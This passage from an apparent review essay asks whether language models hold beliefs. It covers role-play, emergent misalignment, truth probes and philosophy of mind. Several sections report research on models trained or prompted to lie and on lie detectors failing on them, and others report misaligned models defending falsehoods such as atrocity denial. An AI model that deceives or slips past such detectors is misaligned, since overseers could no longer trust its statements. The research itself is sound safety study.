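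Persona fine-tuning therefore changed what the models said much more than what they defended when challenged. They often retracted false claims that the character would have believed, while staying in character. When a statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the same models defended it 65% of the time. They almost never defended false statements that the character would have rejected.

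Some of the character's outlook did affect what the model treated as true. A persona prompt lowered probe scores for every kind of statement, but least for falsehoods that the character believed. In the fine-tuned models, claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge. Claims scoring one standard deviation above average survived about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those one below. The relationship is weak, but it suggests that the probe and the challenge partly measure the same thing.

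Character training had a larger effect. The trained model defended the character's false beliefs, and it also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The probe evidence is less certain. When Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe without adjusting it, the shift shrank to about 0.04. All the effects of character training were also weaker on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Even so, this is the clearest case of a played belief functioning partly like an ordinary one.

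### Emergent misalignment

Sturgeon and colleagues think emergent misalignment differs in kind from role-play. They suggest that fine-tuning on a persona selects a character the model already contains, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes the model's view of the world.

Their best evidence is that the effect spreads to unrelated topics. Medical advice has no bearing on whether the Holocaust happened, yet denials of historical atrocities moved furthest towards "true" in all three models they tested. The shift remained when they scored the misaligned models with the original models' probes. It also grew with heavier training, reaching +0.51 in a Llama model trained on three harmful datasets. The amount of training can't explain the difference from role-play. With 7,049 examples each, a Llama model trained to be Ada Lovelace shifted by 0.17 and stood by 3% of its claims, while a misaligned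 one shifted by 0.44 and stood by 46%.

The behavioural evidence is less convincing than it looks. The misaligned models defended false statements at high rates in every category, including simple errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", even though Llama's probe scores for those errors had hardly changed. The Llama model also defended its false statements more often than true ones (56% compared with 35%), whereas someone whose view of history had changed would still defend the ordinary truths they believed. The training seems to have made the model more likely to defend false statements it had made, whether or not it treated them as true.

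Other researchers explain emergent misalignment through personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that the harmful training strengthens features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. If adjusting one feature can nearly reverse the misalignment, the model probably still has its old knowledge and is playing a worse character. Another possibility is *persona-model collapse*. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the harmful training can erode the representations that keep a model's characters distinct. That might also weaken the boundary between what a villain would say and what the model states as fact.

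These explanations could all be partly right. An experimenter could help separate them by turning down Vetter and colleagues' features in one of Sturgeon and colleagues' models and measuring the probe scores again. If Holocaust denials immediately scored as false again, a persona would explain the shift better than a changed view of history.

### Why the two role-play studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play could reverse a truth probe's ranking, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that it barely changed the probe scores. The studies used different models, but their other differences probably matter more.

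One difference between the studies is where they recorded activations. Lampinen and colleagues recorded them at the "yes" or "no" in the model's own turn, so the model was processing its own assertion. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn and recorded activations at its last word. This could matter because a model playing Darwin needn't treat everything a visitor says as something Darwin believes. But it can't fully explain why the results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they put the statements in the model's turn.

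The questions differed too. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only on the topic of the conversation, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues tested a broad sample of what people of the time believed. Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin prompt describes a careful Victorian naturalist and never mentions the aether, but in the chakra conversation the model had already made claims about chakras over several turns. Whether the context contains the claims being tested looks like the most important difference. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that argued for the false fact was enough to reverse the probe scores. So a context may change the score for a claim much more by asserting it than by describing the kind of person who would make it.

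The probes are also a problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half of these answers in character as people who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers then placed both the true answer and the character's answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the prompt. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier studies failed.

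To find out why, they built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them. In another, it plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but is not allowed to say so. A third makes the false answer more probable. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke an instruction, passed all three and still separated true answers from false ones when the model was playing a character.

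This makes it more likely that Gemma still represented the truth about chakras and that the probe stopped detecting it. Opposite-day examples train a probe to ignore what the user has asked for, but nobody on opposite day sincerely believes the wrong answers, so Lampinen and colleagues' second probe could still have been detecting what the current speaker believes. But von Klinski and colleagues used short persona prompts, so they haven't shown that their probe would still work in a long conversation.

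Both teams studied Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which makes a direct test possible. An experimenter could replay the chakra conversation to one copy of the model and give another copy a short prompt to play a chakra healer. The experimenter would give both copies the same true and false answers, once in the user's turn and once in the model's own, and score those answers with both teams' probes. The experimenter would then challenge each copy and give it a practical task that depends on the facts, such as advising a friend with chest pain. If the new probe still ranked the answers correctly and the model recommended a doctor, the role-play would have stayed separate from what the model treats as true. The role-play would have leaked if both probes reversed and the model recommended chakra healing.

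To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, the experimenter would also need to delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model could still return to the facts when challenged. (Whose view such a probe measures is a separate question.)

### What weakens the quarantine

On present evidence, models best separate a belief from what they treat as true when the text states who holds it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every model with at least 1.5 billion parameters gave the true answer at least 98% of the time after reading that someone believed otherwise. The separation is weaker when the model has been asserting the false view in its own turn. Even then, the change in what it treats as true mostly stays within the topic, and when challenged, the model usually abandons claims that rest only on a prompt or light fine-tuning.

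Heavier training can remove the protection. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to remove it on purpose. They put false facts in a marked part of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. An ordinary Qwen3-8B sometimes answered as if such a fact were true, but it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt, so in Cosmides and Tooby's terms it kept the source tag. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared when Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activations into vocabulary.

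They then trained the model on documents that treated many such facts as true, each with its fact in the marked place, and tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model used the fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The words for falsehood also no longer surfaced. The new beliefs were still shallower than those of a model trained on documents about one particular fact, and the model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back.

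Sutradhar and Roger tried to train the model to accept a false fact only while it was in the prompt. This worked only when each training step made small changes to the weights. With larger changes, the model kept asserting the false facts when the prompt no longer contained them.

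## Whose view the model's "reality" answer expresses

After reading that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model can still answer that the final is really in New Jersey. That answer contradicts James's view, but it doesn't have to be the model's own view.

### Four candidates

A model's answer about reality could express any of these:

- *What the text asserts.* Anna's cup is red because the author of the story made it red.
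- *What most human writers would say.* A network that learns to predict human text also learns common mistakes. If most people who write about goldfish claim that they forget everything within seconds, the network will probably complete a sentence about goldfish in the same way.
- *What the assistant character holds.* Developers train models to answer as a particular character, a helpful AI assistant, and further training can change that character's views. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and put the number of US states at 38.
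- *What the network itself treats as true.* An author who knows that water boils at 100°C can write a character who says it boils at 50°C. A network might likewise rely on a fact whichever character is speaking, even one who denies it.

On most questions all four agree. Paris is the capital of France according to textbooks, most writers and the assistant, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model is following.

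### Reality in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

The colour of Anna's cup comes from the prompt, whereas "New Jersey" has to come from the network's weights, because the prompt mentions only Los Angeles. The experiments described so far divide as follows:

| Experiments | Where the "real" answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Steele and colleagues on cups, painters and paintings | The prompt |
| The stories used by Zhu, Prakash, Trott, Rivière and their colleagues | The prompt |
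| Wang and colleagues on James; Nguyen and Salim on users' false beliefs | The weights |
| Lampinen and colleagues, Sturgeon and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues on role-play | The weights |
| Slocum and colleagues, and Sutradhar and Roger, on planted facts | The weights, in competition with a prompt or new training |

The reality router in the cup experiments selects the colour that the text presents as fact. A person who reads the story and answers "red" doesn't believe that the cup exists. Their answer is more like a statement about a novel than one about a real event, which may be why people can use so much of the same mental machinery for paintings and stories as for beliefs.

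Steele and colleagues describe their reality readout as close to the truth directions that other researchers have found with probes, but they treat reality as one frame among several. An experimenter could check how close the two are by copying a reality router from a text about a cup into Wang and colleagues' question about James. If the answer changed from Los Angeles to New Jersey, the same router would work for both facts stated in the text and facts stored in the model. The copied router might well fail, since it was trained to choose between two colours in the text, and the question about James doesn't mention New Jersey.

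### Searching for truth without labels

The question of whose truth a model represents first came up in work on truth probes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their errors, and that a model trained to please human raters would make errors the raters couldn't detect. Human labels don't solve this, because people mislabel the statements they are wrong about. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows without telling the probe which answers are true.

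Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question:

1. Write each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" recording from every "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word is there.
3. Have a probe turn each recording into a probability that the answer is true. Call these p₁ for "Yes" and p₀ for "No".
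4. Adjust the probe to make the following as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

[p₁ − (1 − p₀)]² + (min{p₁, p₀})²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

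Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have found knowledge that the model was no longer expressing, though the unusual prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA. The researchers noticed that models behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers.

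These results can't distinguish the network's view from that of human writers. People had supplied the right answers to the test questions, such as whether a film review was positive, so a probe that detected what a person would say would have done just as well.

### Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the method's formula doesn't favour knowledge over any other property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether the last word is "banana". For any such property, a probe can set p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other. Both terms are then zero, the best possible score, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on what is true.

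The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still tend to find probes that track knowledge, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In each setting, they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

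In the next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everybody copies. After each review they wrote, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or that she thought it was negative, and then asked for the model's own opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get such a clear result.

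The probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two opinion words in the prompt match.

A third experiment rules this out. The prompt now began with a few worked examples in which Alice sorted short texts by topic. She sorted them correctly except when the topic was a company, when she always gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The prompt ended with a new text that she had not sorted. When that text was about a company, almost half the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly identified companies correctly.

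Even here, Alice's answer is also the most likely continuation of the prompt, so the probes may have detected the upcoming text rather than her opinion. In either case, they did not detect the model's knowledge about companies.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made a similar criticism in the same year. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. A flat-earther's beliefs, for example, can be consistent with each other and still be false.

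Burns suggested that a network would represent only a few such viewpoints, so researchers could list them and pick out the network's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a network can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Zhu and colleagues' probes for Noor the barista's beliefs give this view some support, since her viewpoint matters only in one story. Even with a short list, researchers would need a way to tell which viewpoint was the network's.

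### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent probes use labels, so they face the problem Burns and colleagues tried to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what researchers know.

In practice, researchers often use the assistant's usual answer as the label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what the assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this with five samples per question. They chose this standard for safety reasons, since a false answer can do the same harm whichever character gives it.

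By that standard, some probes now work well. Von Klinski and colleagues score them on a scale where 1 means a probe ranks every true answer above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. When Llama 3.3 70B processed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, their new probe scored 0.976, while an earlier probe, which relies on asking the model "Did you lie?", scored 0.328.

The new probe therefore doesn't follow the character in the prompt. But von Klinski and colleagues had discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the assistant's answer matched the facts and presumably the view of most well-informed writers, so the probe could be tracking any of the three.

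Other results suggest caution about any single probe. Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search on Gemma 3. With an empty prompt, it usually beat chance. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and it wasn't reliable even on general questions. There may also be no single truth direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that some directions track truth across many subjects while others work only in one.

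The labels are also open to doubt. Researchers may conclude that a model is lying because it contradicts something it says elsewhere. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change what the model believes, so the contradictory answer might be honest. They also think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone.

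### Is the default view a character's view?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is central to how language models work. If so, the assistant is also a role, the one a model plays when nothing in the prompt leads it to play another. "New Jersey" is then what the assistant would say, just as "Los Angeles" is what James would say. This is roughly how Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, interpret the truth probe that reversed during role-play. On this view, there is no special reason to treat the answers a model gives at the start of a conversation as its own.

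A language model might represent truth as a trait of certain writers. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment with language models trained on equations from several imaginary agents. In one version of the data, the truthful agents formed a recognisable group. Probes that predicted whether a model would answer truthfully worked better on models trained on that version, even for arithmetic operations the probes hadn't been trained on. A truth probe might therefore be detecting the kind of writer who tends to be right.

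Marks and colleagues propose a more detailed theory in *The persona selection model*. A network first learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further on examples of how an assistant should respond, which is called post-training. According to this theory, each example is evidence about what the assistant is like. It raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the rest. The conversation so far provides further evidence, so the assistant can vary from one context to another.

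This would explain the 38 states. Someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the past, so the training made a 19th-century assistant more likely. The network needn't have lost any knowledge of the modern United States.

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the assistant, as we do to a character in a story, but that attributing them to the network may be a mistake. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature. An assistant's mistakes can likewise come from the character or from the network. When an assistant miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues suspect that the network doesn't know the number.

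They leave open whether the network has any views of its own behind the assistant's. At one extreme, the network is like an alien actor with its own aims, who might hold views that the assistant never expresses. At the other, it is like a computer running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have views. In that case, the network would still contain a lot of information about the world, but as part of the machinery that runs the simulation.

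When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the sentence came from the middle of a programming file. Marks and colleagues see such behaviour as evidence against the alien actor view, because outside a chat the model seems to have no more aims than a plain text predictor.

The other observation complicates this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would have to solve a problem about dice if the coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, the network showed no such preference before post-training.

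The assistant's preferences evidently affected a prediction about something the assistant doesn't control. If its opinions affect predictions in the same way, training the assistant to hold a view could change what the network predicts in every context, and it would be very hard to tell the assistant's view apart from the network's predictions.

### A test with four different answers

To separate the candidates, an experimenter needs a fact on which all four disagree. This is difficult with real facts, but the experimenter could invent a metal and control everything that a model learns about it:

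1. The training data includes thousands of furnace logs in which the metal melts at 600°C, though no sentence gives its melting point.
2. It also includes a much larger number of articles and forum posts in which people say that the metal melts at 500°C.
3. Post-training rewards the assistant for saying 700°C.
4. The prompt contains a story in which the metal really melts at 800°C.

The experimenter would ask the model for the metal's real melting point, with and without the story, and score all four temperatures with a truth probe trained on ordinary facts. An answer of 800°C would come from the text, 500°C from human writers and 700°C from the assistant. Repeating the experiment with the temperatures swapped would show whether the model is just biased toward certain numbers.

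An answer of 600°C would be the best sign that the network has a view of its own, but it would not be enough by itself, because a furnace log is only another kind of text. The model might give 600°C only when it continues a log, in which case it would have a different habit for each kind of text and no view of its own.

A better sign would come from a story about a forum writer who is sure that the metal melts at 500°C and who heats one piece to 550°C and another to 650°C. If the model predicts that the first piece stays solid and the second melts, it is relying on 600°C, not the writer's 500°C. If it were relying on the assistant's 700°C, it would predict that both pieces stay solid. The experimenter could then delete the direction that the truth probe uses. If the model's predictions stay the same, they don't depend on what the probe detects.

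Existing studies separate some of the views that a model's "reality" answer might express. Von Klinski and colleagues separated a played character's view from the assistant's. Farquhar and colleagues tried unsupervised probes on questions designed to elicit misconceptions common among human writers. The probes did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt told the model to take the questions literally, so the view they found depended partly on the prompt's wording.

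Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, come closest to separating what a model says from what it treats as true. They used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to tasks outside their training. The researchers also tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models, but those that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning remained accurate, at 82%, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

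A belief that appears in written reasoning could still belong to a character, like the thoughts an actor speaks in a soliloquy. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a network treats this reasoning as the assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps it simulate the assistant.

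## Whether a separating mechanism justifies saying that the model believes

Suppose researchers establish that a model keeps "Los Angeles", which it attributes to James, apart from "New Jersey", which it attributes to nobody. It is tempting to conclude that the model believes the World Cup final is in New Jersey. Written out, the argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. The model separates content that it attributes to someone from content that it attributes to nobody.
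2. The unattributed content plays the role of belief, which means that it guides what the model infers and does.
3. That role belongs to the model, and not to the author of a text or to a character the model is playing.
4. Therefore, the model has beliefs.

The conclusion follows if having a content in the role of belief is all there is to believing it, as Nichols and Stich hold.

The experiments on routers and attention heads support only the first premise, but they support it well. When Steele and colleagues deleted the reality router from OLMo-2-7B, the model could no longer correctly report the cup's real colour, but it could still report what Anna believed. The separation sometimes fails, especially when the model itself has been asserting the false view. But people also mix up their own beliefs with those they attribute to others, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

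### Believing without separating

A one-year-old who crawls to the biscuit cupboard presumably believes there are biscuits in it. Dogs seem to have beliefs too. Smith and colleagues point out that belief, desire and action form a triad, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. If a hungry dog heads for an unattended plate, it probably believes there is food on it. The dog can have this belief without knowing that its owner has beliefs.

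So a mechanism for separating one's own beliefs from other people's isn't necessary for having beliefs, and a language model without one might still believe things. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued instead that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief. If he were right, we would need another explanation of the dog's behaviour, and it is hard to find one that predicts it as well.

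A more modest reply is that infants and dogs have little to separate, because they learn mostly from what they see, hear and smell. A language model learns from text in which people contradict one another, and its prompts often contain other people's opinions. If each opinion it read replaced the one before, it would be odd to say that the model believed the final was in New Jersey just because it had read that last.

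This reply shows that a system that reads other people's opinions needs separation to have stable beliefs, but not that it needs separation to have beliefs at all. If the pupil study is right, its nine-month-olds still had a belief about where the object was, though it was a false one picked up from someone else.

### Separating without believing

A database could have one row for each object and two columns, "Anna" and "World". The row for the cup has "blue" under "Anna" and "red" under "World". A program that answers questions from this database reads the "Anna" column when asked what Anna thinks and the "World" column when asked about reality, so it never returns one in place of the other.

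The database would also pass tests like the ones Steele and colleagues ran. "Blue" is the same word in both columns, as it is in the value slot, and the choice of column acts as a router. Deleting the "World" column would spoil only the answers about reality. Yet nobody would say the database believes the cup is red. If someone swapped the two headings, nothing inside the database would go wrong, because the headings matter only to the people who use it.

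The best reply is to imagine the database connected to a robot that fetches cups. The robot's camera updates the "World" column whenever it sees fresh paint, and updates the "Anna" column only when Anna is there to see the paint too. When asked for a red cup, the robot checks the "World" column and drives to the right shelf. Swapping the headings would now make the robot bring the wrong cup, so the "World" column has started to work like a Belief Box.

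But the robot would have the same claim to beliefs if it had only the "World" column, because that claim rests on the column's connection to perception and action. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on its second premise rather than its first.

### What the three theories presuppose

Leslie explains why a quoted copy of a representation lacks the original's usual effects on thought and action. He doesn't explain why the original has those effects, and instead makes them part of his definition of a primary representation.

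Perner likewise takes the infant's first model of the world for granted, so both theories begin with someone who already has beliefs.

Children act on what they see long before they pretend, so it is reasonable to assume that they believe whatever their minds leave unquoted. We can't assume the same of a language model. Nearly everything it learned from was written by somebody else, so it may leave content unquoted without believing it. Finding Leslie's quotation marks or Perner's vicarious files inside a model would show how it represents someone else's belief, but not whether it has beliefs of its own.

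According to Nichols and Stich, a representation is a belief because of its role in inference and action. On their account, a creature with a Belief Box and no Possible World Box would still have beliefs. Whether a language model has beliefs therefore depends on whether any of its representations has that role.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, break the role down into four requirements for a representation inside a model:

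- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly be right.
- *Coherence*: the representation should be consistent, and it should give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded. If it scores "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: researchers should be able to read the representation in the same way whatever the subject, from cities to arithmetic.
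- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to say.

All four are matters of degree, and none is enough by itself. Accuracy is the easiest to achieve by accident, because something other than truth may match the right answers in a set of test questions. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their dataset included sentences like "Penguins can fly" without negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently learned something other than truth.

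Coherence has the same weakness, as work on contrast-consistent search showed. As for uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could change when the statements were negated. But Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. A mind could track truth differently for each subject, so failing this standard is weaker evidence against belief than failing the others.

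The use criterion is the closest of the four to Nichols and Stich's idea of a role. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. An experimenter pushes that representation towards "false" and then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model uses the representation as a belief, it should recommend something worse than an umbrella, such as a newspaper.

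The results on separation only partly meet this standard. Changing the value slot or a router changes the colour a model reports. But a belief should affect what the model concludes and does, and reporting a colour is a very small part of that.

### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

In their July 2026 paper on paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals, Steele and colleagues tested whether the colour a model reports is also the one it reasons from. Each text gave an object a colour and stated the rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule correctly every time. The researchers then trained one slice of its activations to control the colour it reported and another to control the person it named, and tried each slice on both questions.

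| Model | What the slice was trained to control | Reported colour changed | Named person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

An experimenter can therefore make Qwen call a blue cup red while it still sends the cup to Anna. If one representation of the cup's colour did everything a belief does, changing it should have changed both answers.

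The result is weaker in Falcon3, where the colour slice also changed the person about half the time. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the rule, so its results aren't evidence either way. Each figure comes from a single training run, with 240 test items in Qwen's case. The two slices do point in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3 (1 would mean they lined up, and 0 that they were perpendicular).

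Steele and colleagues conclude that the model reports one value and reasons with another. A less surprising explanation is that the second slice contains the conclusion, not a second copy of the colour. They always make such swaps in Qwen at layer 34 of 36. By then the model may already have worked out who gets the cup, so changing the colour would be too late to change the person it names. In Falcon3 they made the swap at layer 13 of 22, with more layers still to run, and the colour slice did affect the person named. The two models may differ in other ways, so it would be worth repeating the colour swap at earlier layers of Qwen. If the person named then changed too, the model would be using one representation of the colour for both answers.

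Even if the model uses two representations, they may agree when nobody interferes with either one. Someone can disconnect a car's speedometer without changing the car's speed, but on an ordinary journey its reading matches the speed.

### One degree of belief behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers match in ordinary use, without looking inside it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models considered whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, judged from the transcript of a game of Werewolf whether a particular player was the one secretly playing the werewolf, and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

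For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief. If P is the probability that the model takes an action, then

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)]

The values of α and β are fixed for each question, and β is always positive, so a stronger belief makes the action more likely. Only *z* varies from case to case. If a model's answers were unrelated, no single number could predict them.

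For the most capable models, a single number, *z*, predicted their answers well. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Their predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. Asking a model for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one answer had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the others combined.

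Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. In one wording, the model should act if the probability is above one third. In another, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, the model can make a bet that wins two points or loses one. In all three, acting when the probability is above one third gives the best average result. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail.

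This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for capable models and simple decisions like these. It links the probabilities a model gives to the choices it makes, which the experiments on Anna's cup don't do. But the choices were all answers to questions, and they had no consequences for the model.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A more specific worry is that a model simulating a consistent character would pass the same test. In the Werewolf cases, each model answered using only what one player could know, so the degree of belief might be the player's rather than the model's. An experimenter could check by asking the model what James would decide about a patient if he had seen only half of the test results. If a single number predicted those answers equally well, the method would detect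 coherent beliefs without showing whose they are.

### Playing a role and realising it

The third premise is that whatever plays the role of belief belongs to the model. A "reality" answer could instead reflect the view presented in the text, the view of most human writers or that of the assistant character. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to discuss this without first settling what real belief is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as saying that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. This leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that a flat has a certain shape.

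Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. Two conversations with the same model could then involve two believers who disagree.

Smolin and Wilder's results partly fit this. They had two models start reasoning about a case five times, and after each start they asked several times how likely the event was. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which start the model was continuing from. Answers that followed one start still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So part of what looks like a belief comes from the weights, which every conversation shares, and part comes from the particular conversation.

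Chalmers also distinguishes playing a role from *realising* it. An actor who plays Darwin keeps their own opinions about biology. To realise a role is, roughly, to be what the role describes. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his claim in an online debate that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes one of his reasons from the 2025 paper, which is that post-training shapes the assistant and no other character.

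Jack Lindsey replied that the same model can continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born. It would be odd to say the model realises Kennedy. If it is only playing him, we need a reason to think it does something different with the assistant.

The post that reports the debate describes a difference between the assistant and a simulated Kennedy. The real Kennedy could phone his wife or sign a cheque, but a simulated Kennedy who tried would soon find that nothing happened. The assistant's picture of itself as an AI with users, files and a Python interpreter holds up much better when the model acts on it. This difference matters for beliefs that the model can test by acting, such as whether a program runs. It matters less for a question like where the final is, because a wrong answer in a chat usually has no consequences that the model would detect.

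Alternatively, the assistant may have spread so far through the network that no other view is left to separate from it. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes an informal test in which two open models continued the user's half of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a human user, although some of its assistant habits showed through. Gemma 4 31B tended to repeat one word endlessly or switch to the assistant's voice. That might mean that the assistant has spread this far in Gemma, or only that Gemma has lost the ability to write as anyone else.

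Sturgeon and colleagues compared a character's false beliefs with other falsehoods partly to test Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising one. A model that drops Darwin's belief in the aether as soon as someone questions it is only playing Darwin, whereas one that defends the belief and reasons from it has moved towards realising him. This test is hard to apply to the assistant, because its views match the facts on most questions, leaving no false belief to drop.

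Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* why behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model has mental states or is only playing a role. A good role-player behaves, by definition, much like someone with the relevant mental states, and theories of role-play are often vague about where the two should differ. Sometimes what a model says reveals the role-play, as when a GPT model, asked what made it anxious, described its heart racing and its palms sweating at the thought of giving a speech. A factual statement such as "The final is in New Jersey" contains no such clue.

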